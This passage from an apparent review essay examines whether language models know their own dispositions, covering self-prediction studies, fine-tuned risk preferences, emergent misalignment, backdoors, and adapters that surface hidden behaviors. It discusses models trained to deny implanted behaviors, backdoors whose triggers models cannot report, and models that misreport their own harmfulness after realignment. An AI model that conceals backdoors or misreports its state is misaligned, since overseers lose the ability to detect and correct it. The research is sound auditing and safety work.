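| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

All five differences are statistically significant but small. Other models' explanations provide about 90% of the benefit, and a 3-point difference amounts to roughly one more correct guess in a hundred.

Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But most of these models reason in writing before they answer, so a model that explains its answer may just be summarizing that reasoning, which the other models weren't given. If so, anyone who could read the reasoning would have the same advantage.

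They reply that the Gemma 3 models don't produce such notes and still show an advantage. That advantage is the smallest of the five, though, and falls to 0.8 points when the comparison includes the weaker Gemma models. Tests of other models with their reasoning switched off provide better support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept an advantage of 3.4 points and GPT-5.2 kept one of 8.9 points, although the GPT-5.2 estimate is quite uncertain.

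Even this may not remove the problem entirely, because the researchers randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. A model that explains first can use its explanation as notes when choosing an answer. Results from only the answer-first responses would be more convincing.

The larger weakness is that the other models were giving reasons for their own answers, which happened to be the same, rather than trying to explain the model in question. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 emphasized how recently she had joined, while Claude mentioned her low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed her education and length of service, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted the answer of the model in question correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly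 from the other model's.

This shows that explanations contain real information about how a particular model decides, but not that the information is unavailable to outsiders. An outsider that had studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's decisions might also have noticed that length of service influences them. Binder and colleagues gave their outsiders this kind of opportunity, but Mayne and colleagues did not.

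The result also varies by topic. Six of the seven datasets contain yes-or-no questions about facts from tables, such as medical or employment records. On the seventh, which contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, the average gain was only 6%, and a model's own explanations beat other models' by only 0.9 points. Gemma-3-12B's explanations on these dilemmas made observers considerably worse at predicting it.

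### Predicting one's own mistakes

Ashuach and colleagues used classifiers that read models' hidden states, rather than asking the models. A model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where two models' results differed.

The 5% is smaller than it sounds. It is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC, so its meaning depends on how well the outsider did. In an extended analysis that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, Ashuach and colleagues found that Llama's own hidden states led the best outsider's by 0.018 on a trivia dataset, or 3.5% of the remaining distance. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.50 for Llama and 0.49 for the outsider, so neither did better than chance. Both are averages over all layers, including early ones that contain little useful information, but even at the best layer Llama's implied AUC is only about 0.53.

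The researchers considered the objection that disputed questions are just harder, and answered that extra difficulty should hurt both classifiers equally. But on these questions, signs of its own success also mislead the outsider and could even push its performance below chance.

The pattern across layers is better evidence. On factual questions, the advantage is near zero in the early layers, appears around layers 10 to 15 and then grows, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving a fact or failing to. There is no such pattern on math questions, and on one dataset of school problems the outsiders mostly did better. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models differ in what they remember, but that the difficulty of a math problem depends on the problem itself.

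The two tasks also had different limits on answer length, which could explain this result. The models could write at most 32 tokens for a factual question but up to 2,048 for a math problem. The classifiers read the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. At that point a model may have retrieved the name of a river, but it can't have finished a long calculation. The advantage may therefore depend on how much of the answer the model has worked out by then, rather than on whether the question is about facts or math.

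### What separates the positive results from the null results?

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What has to be predicted | Training on the model's behavior | Outsider | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Thousands of examples | Another model with the same data | 13 to 17 points |
| Li and colleagues | The answer without a hint | Yes | Another model with the same data | 7 to 25 points |
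| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether an edit changes a longer response | 23,944 examples | Another model with the same data | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates across many situations | None in the main test | Other models, and questions about AI in general | About 0.02 in correlation |
| Mayne and colleagues | A yes-or-no answer, from an explanation | None | Other models explaining the same answer | 2 to 4 points |
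| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct | Classifiers only | Another model's hidden states | About 5% on disputed facts, none in math |

The amount of training explains little by itself. Binder and colleagues found a large advantage, while *Would this change your answer?* found none with roughly as much data, and Mayne and colleagues found a small one with no training. The variety of questions might matter more. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that because its questions are so diverse, both models first have to learn how the target generally behaves, and that an advantage might appear only after that. This is possible, but the paper doesn't show that an advantage appears with more data.

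The choice of outsider probably affects whether a test finds an advantage. An advantage is easier to find against outsiders that know nothing about the target, as in Mayne and colleagues' test, than against outsiders that can draw on the measured behavior of many other models, as in Blandfort and Pawar's. But the choice of outsider can't explain why Li and colleagues found an advantage and *Would this change your answer?* did not, because both used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and gave the outsider the same data as the model itself.

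The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation, even though both concern the effect of changing a prompt. Li and colleagues asked models for a single letter, the answer they would give to a multiple-choice question without its hint. In the other study, a model had to judge whether an edit to the prompt would change how often a behavior appears in longer responses. A model can't write two sets of responses and compare them in a single pass through its layers, so simulating itself would help little.

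The same limit would explain why training on single responses didn't improve knowledge of general tendencies, and it may explain the difference between facts and math. It doesn't fit every result. *Me, Myself, and π* found that untrained models had an advantage in predicting choices that follow a page of reasoning, although that comparison did not control for similarity. Binder and colleagues found that models had almost no ability to tell whether a user's opinion had biased an answer, even when the answer was short. But that task requires a model to compare two answers, which is harder than working out one.

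*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model can access otherwise hard-to-recover internal information "under appropriate elicitation". Given that condition, almost any null result could mean that the researchers asked in the wrong way. The hypothesis needs to specify when the advantage should appear, and answer length is a good candidate because researchers can vary it directly. They could train the same Qwen and Llama models on equal numbers of claims about one-word answers and full paragraphs, with a near-twin of each model as an additional outsider. If self-simulation is responsible, the advantage over the unrelated model should be clear for single words and shrink as the answers get longer.

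## Can models describe dispositions they acquired in fine-tuning?

Blandfort and Pawar found that models are poor at describing their ordinary tendencies. But models share many of these tendencies, so asking about them is a poor test of self-knowledge. Nobody knows exactly how a model acquired them, either. Researchers can avoid both problems by fine-tuning a model to have a new disposition and then asking about it. In these experiments, models often answer correctly, at least when the question names the kind of disposition.

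### Training on choices, asking about the policy

Betley and colleagues introduced an experimental design in January 2025 in which a model learns a policy, such as always taking the risky option, from examples that contain only choices. The experimenter then asks the model about the policy in a new conversation.

The model is questioned in a new conversation because, if it could see its earlier choices, it could work out the tendency from them, as any reader could. The training data leaves out descriptions of the tendency because otherwise the model could just repeat one. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible explanations for a correct answer under these conditions. The model may have some access to its new tendency, or the training that taught it to take risks may also have taught it, as a side effect, to call itself risk-seeking.

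Betley and colleagues found that models could often describe such policies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that, after training on insecure code, can state "The code I write is insecure". Wang and colleagues later repeated the risk experiment with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and found that it could also identify its trained disposition. They trained models to make cautious choices as well as risky ones, which is a useful control because a model that answered "risk" regardless of its training would be wrong after the cautious training.

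### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

Bozoukov and colleagues reran three of the original experiments in November 2025. They trained models to take gambles in the first and to write code with security flaws in the second. The third used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get a conversation partner who doesn't know about the game to say a secret word. The model wins if the partner says the word, the model never says it, and the partner can't guess it when told the rules afterwards. The researchers trained one model with the secret word "ring" and another with "spring".

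They then asked each model about its disposition in several ways and measured the share of answers that counted as self-aware:

| Disposition | Model | Sample question | Self-aware answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma-2-9B | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 1.00 |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 0.82 |
| Eliciting "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | "What word do you want the user to say?" | 0.72 |
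| Eliciting "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | The same | 0.68 |

These figures are for LoRA adapters on every layer, and a far smaller adapter on a single layer did nearly as well. The paper's results don't include the same models before fine-tuning, so it's hard to tell how much of each score comes from the training. Before fine-tuning, a model would presumably seldom describe its code as insecure. One question about the word game lists ten words, including "ring", and asks which one the model wants the user to say, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Other questions ask for a dictionary definition of the word, or for the title of a movie that contains it, and a lucky guess is much less likely on those.

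### Describing a preference or acting on it

The perfect score for risk is weaker evidence of self-description than it seems, because the question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" offers one risky option and one safe one, just like the training examples. A model that has learned to pick the risky option can answer "risk" by making one more risky choice, without describing itself. Similarly, a child who always takes the bigger of two cookies will point to the bigger one when asked which she prefers, even if she has never noticed the habit.

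Lindsey makes a related distinction. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the part of a model that makes it output the word "love" and then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", because such answers usually begin that way, and then add "love" because the stimulation makes that word more likely. The answer is true, but the model need not have registered anything about its own state before completing it. Lindsey therefore prefers questions that require a further step, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thought.

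Bozoukov and colleagues also use some questions that are better in this respect. One tells the model that it has been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asks which way that is. This question asks for a description, although a model with a general tendency to use words like "risky" might still pass. The question about secure or insecure code is better still, because the model learned to write flawed programs, and repeating that behavior would produce another flawed program rather than the word "insecure".

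In the word game, the two kinds of answer can conflict. A winning player never says the target word, so a model that picks "ring" from the list does something its training discouraged. But when asked for a situation in which the word would come up naturally, the model could answer by continuing to play, since players win by steering the conversation toward such situations. The paper gives one overall score per disposition, so it doesn't show whether the models did worse on the questions they couldn't answer by acting on what they had learned.

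### One hundred characters with random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues designed a more demanding test, first released in May 2025 and revised that November. Their models had to report preferences as numbers, which they don't produce when choosing an option.

They made up 100 decision-makers, most of them named after well-known characters, and gave each one a kind of product or service to choose. Macbeth always chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Jason Bourne chooses between central vacuum systems, which differ in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. For every character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. A weight of −80 on noise means that the character strongly prefers quiet machines, and a weight of 80 that he strongly prefers loud ones. The character takes whichever option has the higher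 score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w₁ to w₅ are the weights and x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes, rescaled so that a difference in decibels can be compared with a difference in feet.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 for each character. The training examples contained the options and the preferred answer, but not the weights. Because the weights were random, a character was as likely to prefer a low ceiling as a high one, so the models could not guess the weights from common sense.

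### Recovering weights from choices

Fine-tuning doesn't instill the weights perfectly, so the researchers gave each model 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights it was actually using.

An invented example with two attributes shows how this works. Suppose a model gives the size of a condo a weight of 60 and street noise a weight of −40. In each of these choices, option A is both larger and noisier than option B. The differences are fractions of the attribute's full range:

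| A's extra size | A's extra noise | 60 × size − 40 × noise | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 | A |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | −2 | B |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 1 | A |

A researcher sees everything except the third column. In the first choice, A wins with equal amounts of extra size and extra noise, so size matters more to the model than noise. In the second, 0.30 of extra size doesn't make up for 0.50 of extra noise, so noise matters more than 0.6 times as much as size. In the third, 0.35 is enough, so noise matters less than 0.7 times as much. The true ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67. Three choices are therefore enough to estimate the ratio quite well, but not to tell whether the weights are 60 and −40 or 6 and −4.

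With five attributes and occasional inconsistent choices, the researchers need a statistical version of this reasoning. They use logistic regression, which finds the weights that best fit the formula

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅))

where P(A) is the probability of picking A and d₁ to d₅ are the differences between the two options. If the options score equally, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

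### How accurate the reports were

To get the model's own account, the researchers showed it two options and asked it to decide between them without revealing the decision. It had to state only "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions", on a scale from −100 to 100. They did this ten times per character, in separate conversations, and averaged the answers. The main results are correlations across the 500 weights:

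| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and intended weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reports by the model before any fine-tuning, and weights in use after it | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports after training on choices, and weights in use | .54 | .50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports, and weights in use | .74 | .75 |

The second row controls for common sense. Fine-tuning may have left some of a model's original preferences in place, and the model could describe those correctly by reporting what most people would want. If that explained the results, the original models should also have guessed the weights fairly well, but they did not.

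A correlation of .54 is far from perfect. If the weights followed a bell curve, the models would get the direction of a preference right about two times in three. But the models had never seen the weights, and even for people, the highest correlation anyone has observed between reported weights and the weights behind their choices is about .80, according to Plunkett and colleagues.

This is better evidence that models can describe their dispositions than the question about risk or safety. A model needs more than a learned tendency to choose quiet vacuum cleaners to output five numbers, one each for noise, suction power and three other attributes, in roughly the right proportions. Singh and colleagues, who are skeptical of most claims about introspection in language models, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind.

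They also point out what it leaves open. The fine-tuning could have stored facts about the characters' preferences, and the model might retrieve these facts instead of monitoring how it reaches a decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept this and say that they did not test whether the models introspect. There is also no outsider in the experiment with the same information. Someone who could watch the model choose could estimate its weights, which is exactly what the researchers do. So the result shows that a model can turn thousands of examples into an accurate description, but not that it has privileged access to what it describes. (The questions are also worded about Macbeth or Thor, which matters for whether the knowledge is about the model itself.)

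### Training models to report more accurately

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, this time on accurate reports. They used one example for each of 50 characters, with the intended weights as the correct answer, and tested the models on the other 50 characters. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The correlation rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini.

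Strictly speaking, an accurate report would give the weights a model actually used. The researchers trained models to report the intended weights instead, because the difference between the two probably reflects common sense, such as a remaining preference for large condos. If they had trained on the weights in use, a model might have improved just by learning to shift its reports toward what most people want.

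The third experiment tested preferences that the researchers had not instilled. It used 100 new characters facing new kinds of decisions, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so each model had to rely on its own idea of what each character would like. The researchers again estimated the weights from the model's choices, using 100 choices per character. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation between estimated and reported weights from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

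Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improves a model's ability to explain its decisions in general. But this test uses a model's untrained preferences, which, unlike random weights, follow common sense and can be guessed from it. A model that chooses the cereal with less sugar because people generally want less sugar can report a negative weight for sugar for the same reason. Atkinson and colleagues, who repeated the first experiment with other models, suspect that this is why most of those models did better than chance before any fine-tuning.

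A better understanding of the scale might explain why the reports improved, though common sense alone does not. A model with a strong preference for quiet machines should report a negative weight for noise. If it treats the scale as a measure of importance, it will answer 80 instead of −80, even though its self-knowledge is accurate. Fifty examples that include negative numbers would correct this error and raise the correlation for both old and new characters. To separate the explanations, one could train another model on the same reports and have it guess the first model's weights. If its guesses improved just as much, the gain would not be evidence of better self-knowledge.

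### The result depends on the model

Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters. All five learned to choose well, and the weights they used correlated at about 0.9 with the intended ones. In this comparison, only the largest model began to report its new weights with some accuracy.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did worse than chance. Their reports correlated negatively with the weights they were using, so a model that had learned to prefer loud vacuum cleaners tended to report that it preferred quiet ones. Because the weights were random, the models could not have been consistently wrong by accident, so something about the learned preferences must have affected the reports, but in the opposite direction. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

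Even the 32-billion-parameter model reported its weights accurately only long after it had learned to choose well. Its reports were accurate by step 3,000, or about 96,000 choices at 32 per step. Plunkett and colleagues trained on 5,000 choices three times over, though with different models and settings.

Letting the model reason in writing before its report removed most of this delay. Its reports were fairly accurate even early in training, though the researchers tried this in only one run. Perhaps the model imagined particular choices in its written reasoning and worked out the weights from them. If so, the information was available early on, but the model couldn't turn it into numbers without intermediate steps.

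Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of Gemma 4. Of the 15 training configurations, only some of those using the 31-billion-parameter model produced both good choices and accurate reports. In the other runs where the model chose well, the correlation between reports and choices was 0.3 or lower. Unlike Qwen's reports, Gemma's did not improve later in a run than its choices did. Either its reports improved along with its choices, or they stayed poor.

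### Models that become harmful and recover

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that its developers would urgently want to know about. Sometimes a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, becomes harmful much more generally and starts to give dangerous advice or insult people, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves reflect this change, and whether those descriptions shift again when further training reverses it.

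They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, called full, mini and nano. They fine-tuned one set of models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Then they "realigned" the models by training them on the same questions with correct answers or secure code. At each stage they took three measurements, all on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

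- **Harmfulness.** The model responded ten times to each of 320 provocative prompts. GPT-4.1 rated the responses, and only the worst of the ten counted.
- **Intentions.** The model chose between harmless and harmful courses of action in hypothetical situations.
- **Self-rating.** The model said whether it was harmless or harmful. It did this by choosing a word, by giving a number, by using a graded scale, or by answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the traits.

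Averaged over the three sizes, the results were:

| Models | Harmfulness | Intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| The same, realigned | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| The same, realigned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The original models scored 0.07 for harmfulness, showed no harmful intentions and rated themselves close to 0. Across all 15 models, self-ratings correlated with harmfulness at 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize and report their own harmfulness, and suggest asking models about themselves as a supplement to ordinary safety tests.

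The self-ratings match the broad pattern of behavior, but less closely after realignment. The trivia models' average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while their average harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The full-size model had mostly recovered, at 0.18, so the two smaller ones must have averaged about 0.55. The smaller models were still often harmful but no longer described themselves that way. Part of the gap may arise because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten responses, so a model can improve a lot on average and still score badly. But a developer relying on the self-ratings would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

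The trivia models' ratings also have a simpler explanation. These models had learned to give wrong answers. If a model treats "Are you harmless or harmful?" as another trivia question to which the right answer is "harmless", it will answer "harmful". It would then be acting on its disposition rather than describing it, much like the model that answers "risk". Similarly, a model that still believed it was honest would reverse that answer and call itself dishonest, whereas a model that knew it lied consistently should lie about that too and call itself honest.

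Some details fit this explanation. The trivia models rated themselves as most harmful when choosing between two words, where reversing an answer is easiest, and as least harmful when giving a number. But the explanation can't account for everything, because the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful than before, and they had not practiced answering questions wrongly. They are therefore better evidence than the trivia models, although their ratings changed less, in line with their smaller change in behavior.

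Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned during fine-tuning to describe themselves as misaligned, without examining themselves. They also warn that a model capable of deception could misreport its state on purpose.

### Asking about hidden behaviors

All the questions so far have been about something specific: risk, security, five named attributes or harmfulness. Someone checking a model for unwanted behavior usually doesn't know what to look for, so they would naturally ask something like "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" Models rarely answer such questions well. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models with implanted behaviors named them less than 10% of the time when asked in general terms, and that larger models did no better than small ones.

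Their remedy is to train models to report their learned behaviors. They implanted hundreds of known behaviors, each in its own copy of a model, and then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each copy describe its behavior. Attaching this introspection adapter to copies with new behaviors of the same general types raised the share of correct descriptions to 77% for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. The adapter even worked to some extent on models that other researchers had trained to deny their behavior. But it also made models report behaviors they didn't have, usually ones from the adapter's training.

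In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a separate adapter for each model they examine. Their method requires the model and its fine-tuning data, but not prior knowledge of what the model learned. They record the model's hidden states as it processes its fine-tuning prompts and ordinary prompts, then take the average difference between the two to get a direction that should correspond to the learned behavior. They then train the adapter to keep the hidden states close to that direction while the model answers general questions about itself. With this training alone, a model that had learned to switch to French might answer in French, so another part of the training keeps it describing the behavior in plain English.

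They tested the method on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behavior, such as replying in French after a certain code word or adding poison to fish recipes, and one had none. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the behavior. For the model without a hidden behavior, a hit meant describing a harmless tendency toward thorough answers. The average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues.

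This way of counting is generous, because if each answer has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of five will be right about 67% of the time. The wrong answers also matter, because a confident false confession can mislead an investigator. With the new method, 29% of all answers described a distinctive behavior that the model did not have, which is still high but lower than the 59% with the introspection adapter.

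The introspection adapter was also unpredictable. It had a hit rate of 1.00 for a model that mixed French phrases into its English and zero for one that switched to French entirely. When the researchers implanted the first behavior again with different fine-tuning settings, the adapter's hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10, while the new method's stayed between 0.61 and 0.81.

To test whether the new adapter just summarizes the fine-tuning data, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied the method to five stages in the training of the French-switching model. All five stages used the same data, but the model learned the behavior only gradually. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model rarely switched to French on cue, and rose above 0.50 once it did so reliably. The reports therefore depend on what the model has learned, at least for this one behavior.

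The reports can also go beyond the training examples. One model was trained only to give absurdly false answers to trivia questions, but it also gave false answers to other kinds of questions. An automatic judge classified 420 of its 500 self-reports as describing a general tendency, such as "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true", rather than repeating details from the training data. Independent raters accepted only about 30% of such classifications across the models they checked. It would also be useful to know whether a language model could have guessed the same thing just by reading the training data.

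These results are harder to interpret as evidence about self-knowledge than those of Plunkett and colleagues. The researchers themselves find the direction that represents the learned behavior, and the adapter keeps the model's hidden states near it. The model then has to describe a concept that someone else has activated. This shows that it can describe what it has learned when given enough help, but the models without an adapter mostly did not.

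Even with that help, the models rarely reported correctly when they would act on their dispositions. With either adapter, a model might correctly report that it switches to French but give the wrong trigger, such as a user greeting it in Spanish, when the real trigger was a code word. Wang and colleagues found a similar failure without adapters for self-reporting. Their models learned to take risks only after a trigger but could not report that they had one.

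## Why do the descriptions match the learned dispositions?

A model fine-tuned to choose gambles also describes itself as risk-seeking, even though it was not trained to do so. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly pushed the model's hidden states in a single direction, and that this push affected both the choices and the self-descriptions. This explains why the two agree, but it is harder to tell whether the description depends on the disposition or only has the same origin.

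### What an adapter adds

For an input x, a LoRA adapter adds (α/r)BAx to a layer's usual output Wx, where A and B are the two small trained tables. If the rank r is 1, A has a single row and B has a single column, so Ax is a number and the adapter always adds a multiple of B. If B is (2, −1, 0), for example, one input might add (6, −3, 0) and another (1, −0.5, 0). The input determines the added vector's length and sign, but its direction is otherwise fixed. An adapter with a rank of 64 can add vectors that point in many directions.

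A steering vector is simpler. The experimenter chooses a vector v and a strength c and replaces a hidden state h with

h + cv

regardless of what the text says. To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### A single direction for risk

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B. *Interim Research Report*, an early online write-up of this work, describes the training data as 288 questions, each with a safe and a risky option. In one, the model chooses between posting a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and posting one that will get either 1,000 likes or none.

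The researchers compared adapters on every layer with an adapter on only one. A single adapter on a layer between about 20 and 30 was enough to match the self-descriptions of the fully adapted model, and layer 22 worked best. They then recorded the vectors that the layer-22 adapter added at 20 tokens of a training question and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Ignoring sign, almost every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1. The adapter could have used 64 independent directions, but it used essentially one for both texts.

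To test whether this kind of change was enough by itself, the researchers replaced the adapter with a randomly initialized steering vector and trained it on the same choices. They added the vector only at the last token before the answer. The steered models described their risk preferences at least as well as the models with adapters did. In the early write-up, a vector made by averaging the adapter's additions also shifted both choices and self-descriptions.

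The direction sometimes has a recognizable meaning. A model turns its last hidden state into a score for every token, and researchers can apply the same step to a steering vector to see which tokens score highest. For the model trained to be safe, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for "reduce" or "less" in several other languages, though the tenth, "clarinet", doesn't fit this pattern. The early write-up also lists the lowest-scoring tokens, which include "thrilling" and "exhilarating".

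Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already has a representation of risk that it uses for many tasks. The training questions cover all sorts of situations, so the easiest way to get them all right is to push the hidden states toward "risky" or "safe" in general. This also affects any other process that uses the representation, including whatever answers "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" On this view, the model can describe its disposition without having to discover it, because training activated a concept the model already had words for.

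They call the hypothesis "fuzzy", and some of their results don't fit it neatly. The vector trained from scratch had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one taken from the adapter, and its top tokens were harder to interpret. In the tasks with code names, such as "City 12345" for London, an obvious candidate for the learned vector is the hidden state for "London" minus the hidden state for the code name. This vector works in early layers, but training finds vectors that look almost nothing like it and that differ between runs. Perhaps many directions lead to the same concept, as the early write-up suggests for caution, and the direction found for risk is only one of several that would work.

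### Is there a separate mechanism for self-description?

In the early write-up, the researchers tried to answer this by adding the extracted vector at different layers and checking where it had an effect. If self-description had its own mechanism, the vector might affect self-descriptions and choices at different layers. They used four sets of questions: choices like those in training, choices in a new format, questions about the model's own risk preferences, and the same questions with "you" removed. The vector worked at roughly the same layers for all four, which they took as a sign that there may be no separate "awareness mechanism".

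One commenter was not convinced, because the vector had a smaller effect on the questions about the model's preferences than on the choices. He thought awareness might still require something else that the vector only partly provides. He also thought that removing "you" changed little, since "which is better, safety or risk?" is still a question about a general preference. One of the researchers replied that effect sizes aren't comparable across different questions, but agreed that the evidence was inconclusive and that a disposition less similar to its description would make a better test.

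### Steering other dispositions

Bozoukov and colleagues provided such a test with insecure code and the word game. They extracted a direction from the adapter's effects, trained another vector from scratch, and measured how often each made a model describe the disposition correctly:

| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
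| Extracted direction | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter can only add one direction, so one direction unsurprisingly captures most of what it does. It is more interesting that adding a constant amount of that direction works about as well as letting the adapter vary the amount with the input. This holds even for the word game, where the description ("I want the user to say 'ring'") is quite different from the trained behavior of never saying the word.

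The researchers also trained two copies of a Qwen model, one on risky choices and the other on insecure code, to test whether they shared a direction for self-awareness. They found no shared direction. The cosine similarities between the risk vectors and the code vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Most were close to zero, though the largest were well above what two random directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions. Risk vectors made the model describe its code as insecure in only about 20% of answers, and code vectors produced the risk description in about 11%. The paper gives no figures for the model without any vector, so even these rates may not reflect any transfer.

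They also removed the part of each risk vector that pointed along a code vector, and self-descriptions of risk hardly changed. The low similarities make this result almost inevitable, because even at a cosine similarity of −0.27, removing the shared part leaves about 96% of the risk vector's length.

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain, and suggest that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" rather than developing a unified awareness. The results are evidence against a general self-awareness direction that fine-tuning switches on, but they don't rule out a general mechanism for self-description. The original model could already have such a mechanism, and the vectors would then only supply the content of the descriptions.

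### A behavior without a description

Models can describe risk-seeking more easily when it is always present. The trigger that Wang and colleagues' models failed to report was part of a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a certain cue, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. Gemma learned almost perfectly to take risks after the trigger and avoid them otherwise, but it answered questions about having a backdoor less accurately than the original model did.

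Strangely, the model could learn the behavior through a steering vector alone, even though the researchers added the same vector with or without the trigger. They tentatively suggest that the vector may change what the last token attends to, so that it draws information from the trigger that pushes the answer toward risk. When they restored the original model's attention queries, which help determine what the last token attends to, the trigger stopped working.

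Ordinary adapters also failed to report the backdoor, so the failure doesn't show that steering vectors are too simple for this kind of self-knowledge. Betley and colleagues had some success with the larger GPT-4o, so Gemma may be too small, or the earlier success may have been partly luck. A commenter on the early write-up suggested that a model trained to play it safe without the trigger may also have learned to deny having a backdoor, because a backdoor sounds unsafe. The researchers had also trained a version that behaved normally without the trigger. It claimed to have a backdoor more often than a control model did, but no more often than the original Gemma, which had none.

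The failure shows that a model can learn a behavior without being able to describe it. This fits the hypothesis about existing concepts. A push toward risk can make the word "risky" more likely, but "I take risks only after this phrase" describes a relation between a prompt and a behavior, and a vector can produce that relation without activating any concept of it. However, the failure would be equally unsurprising if models described themselves by reading their internal states, because without the trigger there may be no risky state to read. Putting the trigger into the question, as the commenter suggested, would be a useful check.

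### Two explanations of the match

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe how a report could be accurate without depending on the disposition. Training on risky choices might change a model's weights in two separate ways, giving it a tendency to take risks and a stored fact that it is risk-seeking. If the tendency disappeared, the model would still call itself risk-seeking. They call this causal bypassing because the training affects the report without going through the disposition. Betley and colleagues had already said they couldn't tell whether the disposition and the report were directly causally linked or were two effects of the same training data. Plunkett and colleagues had raised the same possibility, warning that accurate reports could be a side effect of training.

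Alternatively, the model may read an internal state that also drives its behavior. Lindsey requires introspective reports to be grounded, meaning that the description would change if the internal state were different. He thinks awareness of learned dispositions comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism, and cites the steering results on risk as evidence.

Those results make two separate traces less likely. In a steered model, the added vector is the only thing that has changed, so removing it would remove both the risky choices and the matching description. The description and the behavior then share a cause that is active inside the model while it answers, rather than just a training run in the past. Similarly, nervousness may cause a woman both to talk fast and to say that she is nervous, without her having to hear herself talking fast to know it. By contrast, someone else may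 call herself nervous only because a teacher once wrote it in a school report.

However, a single vector could be the sum of one part that changes choices and another that changes descriptions. Removing the whole vector would not reveal this.

Lindsey's own experiments with Claude models use the same basic technique. He extracts a vector for a concept such as "bread", adds it to the model's hidden states and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey considers the detection more significant than the naming because the vector itself makes the model more likely to produce the concept's name, as in his example of the word "love".

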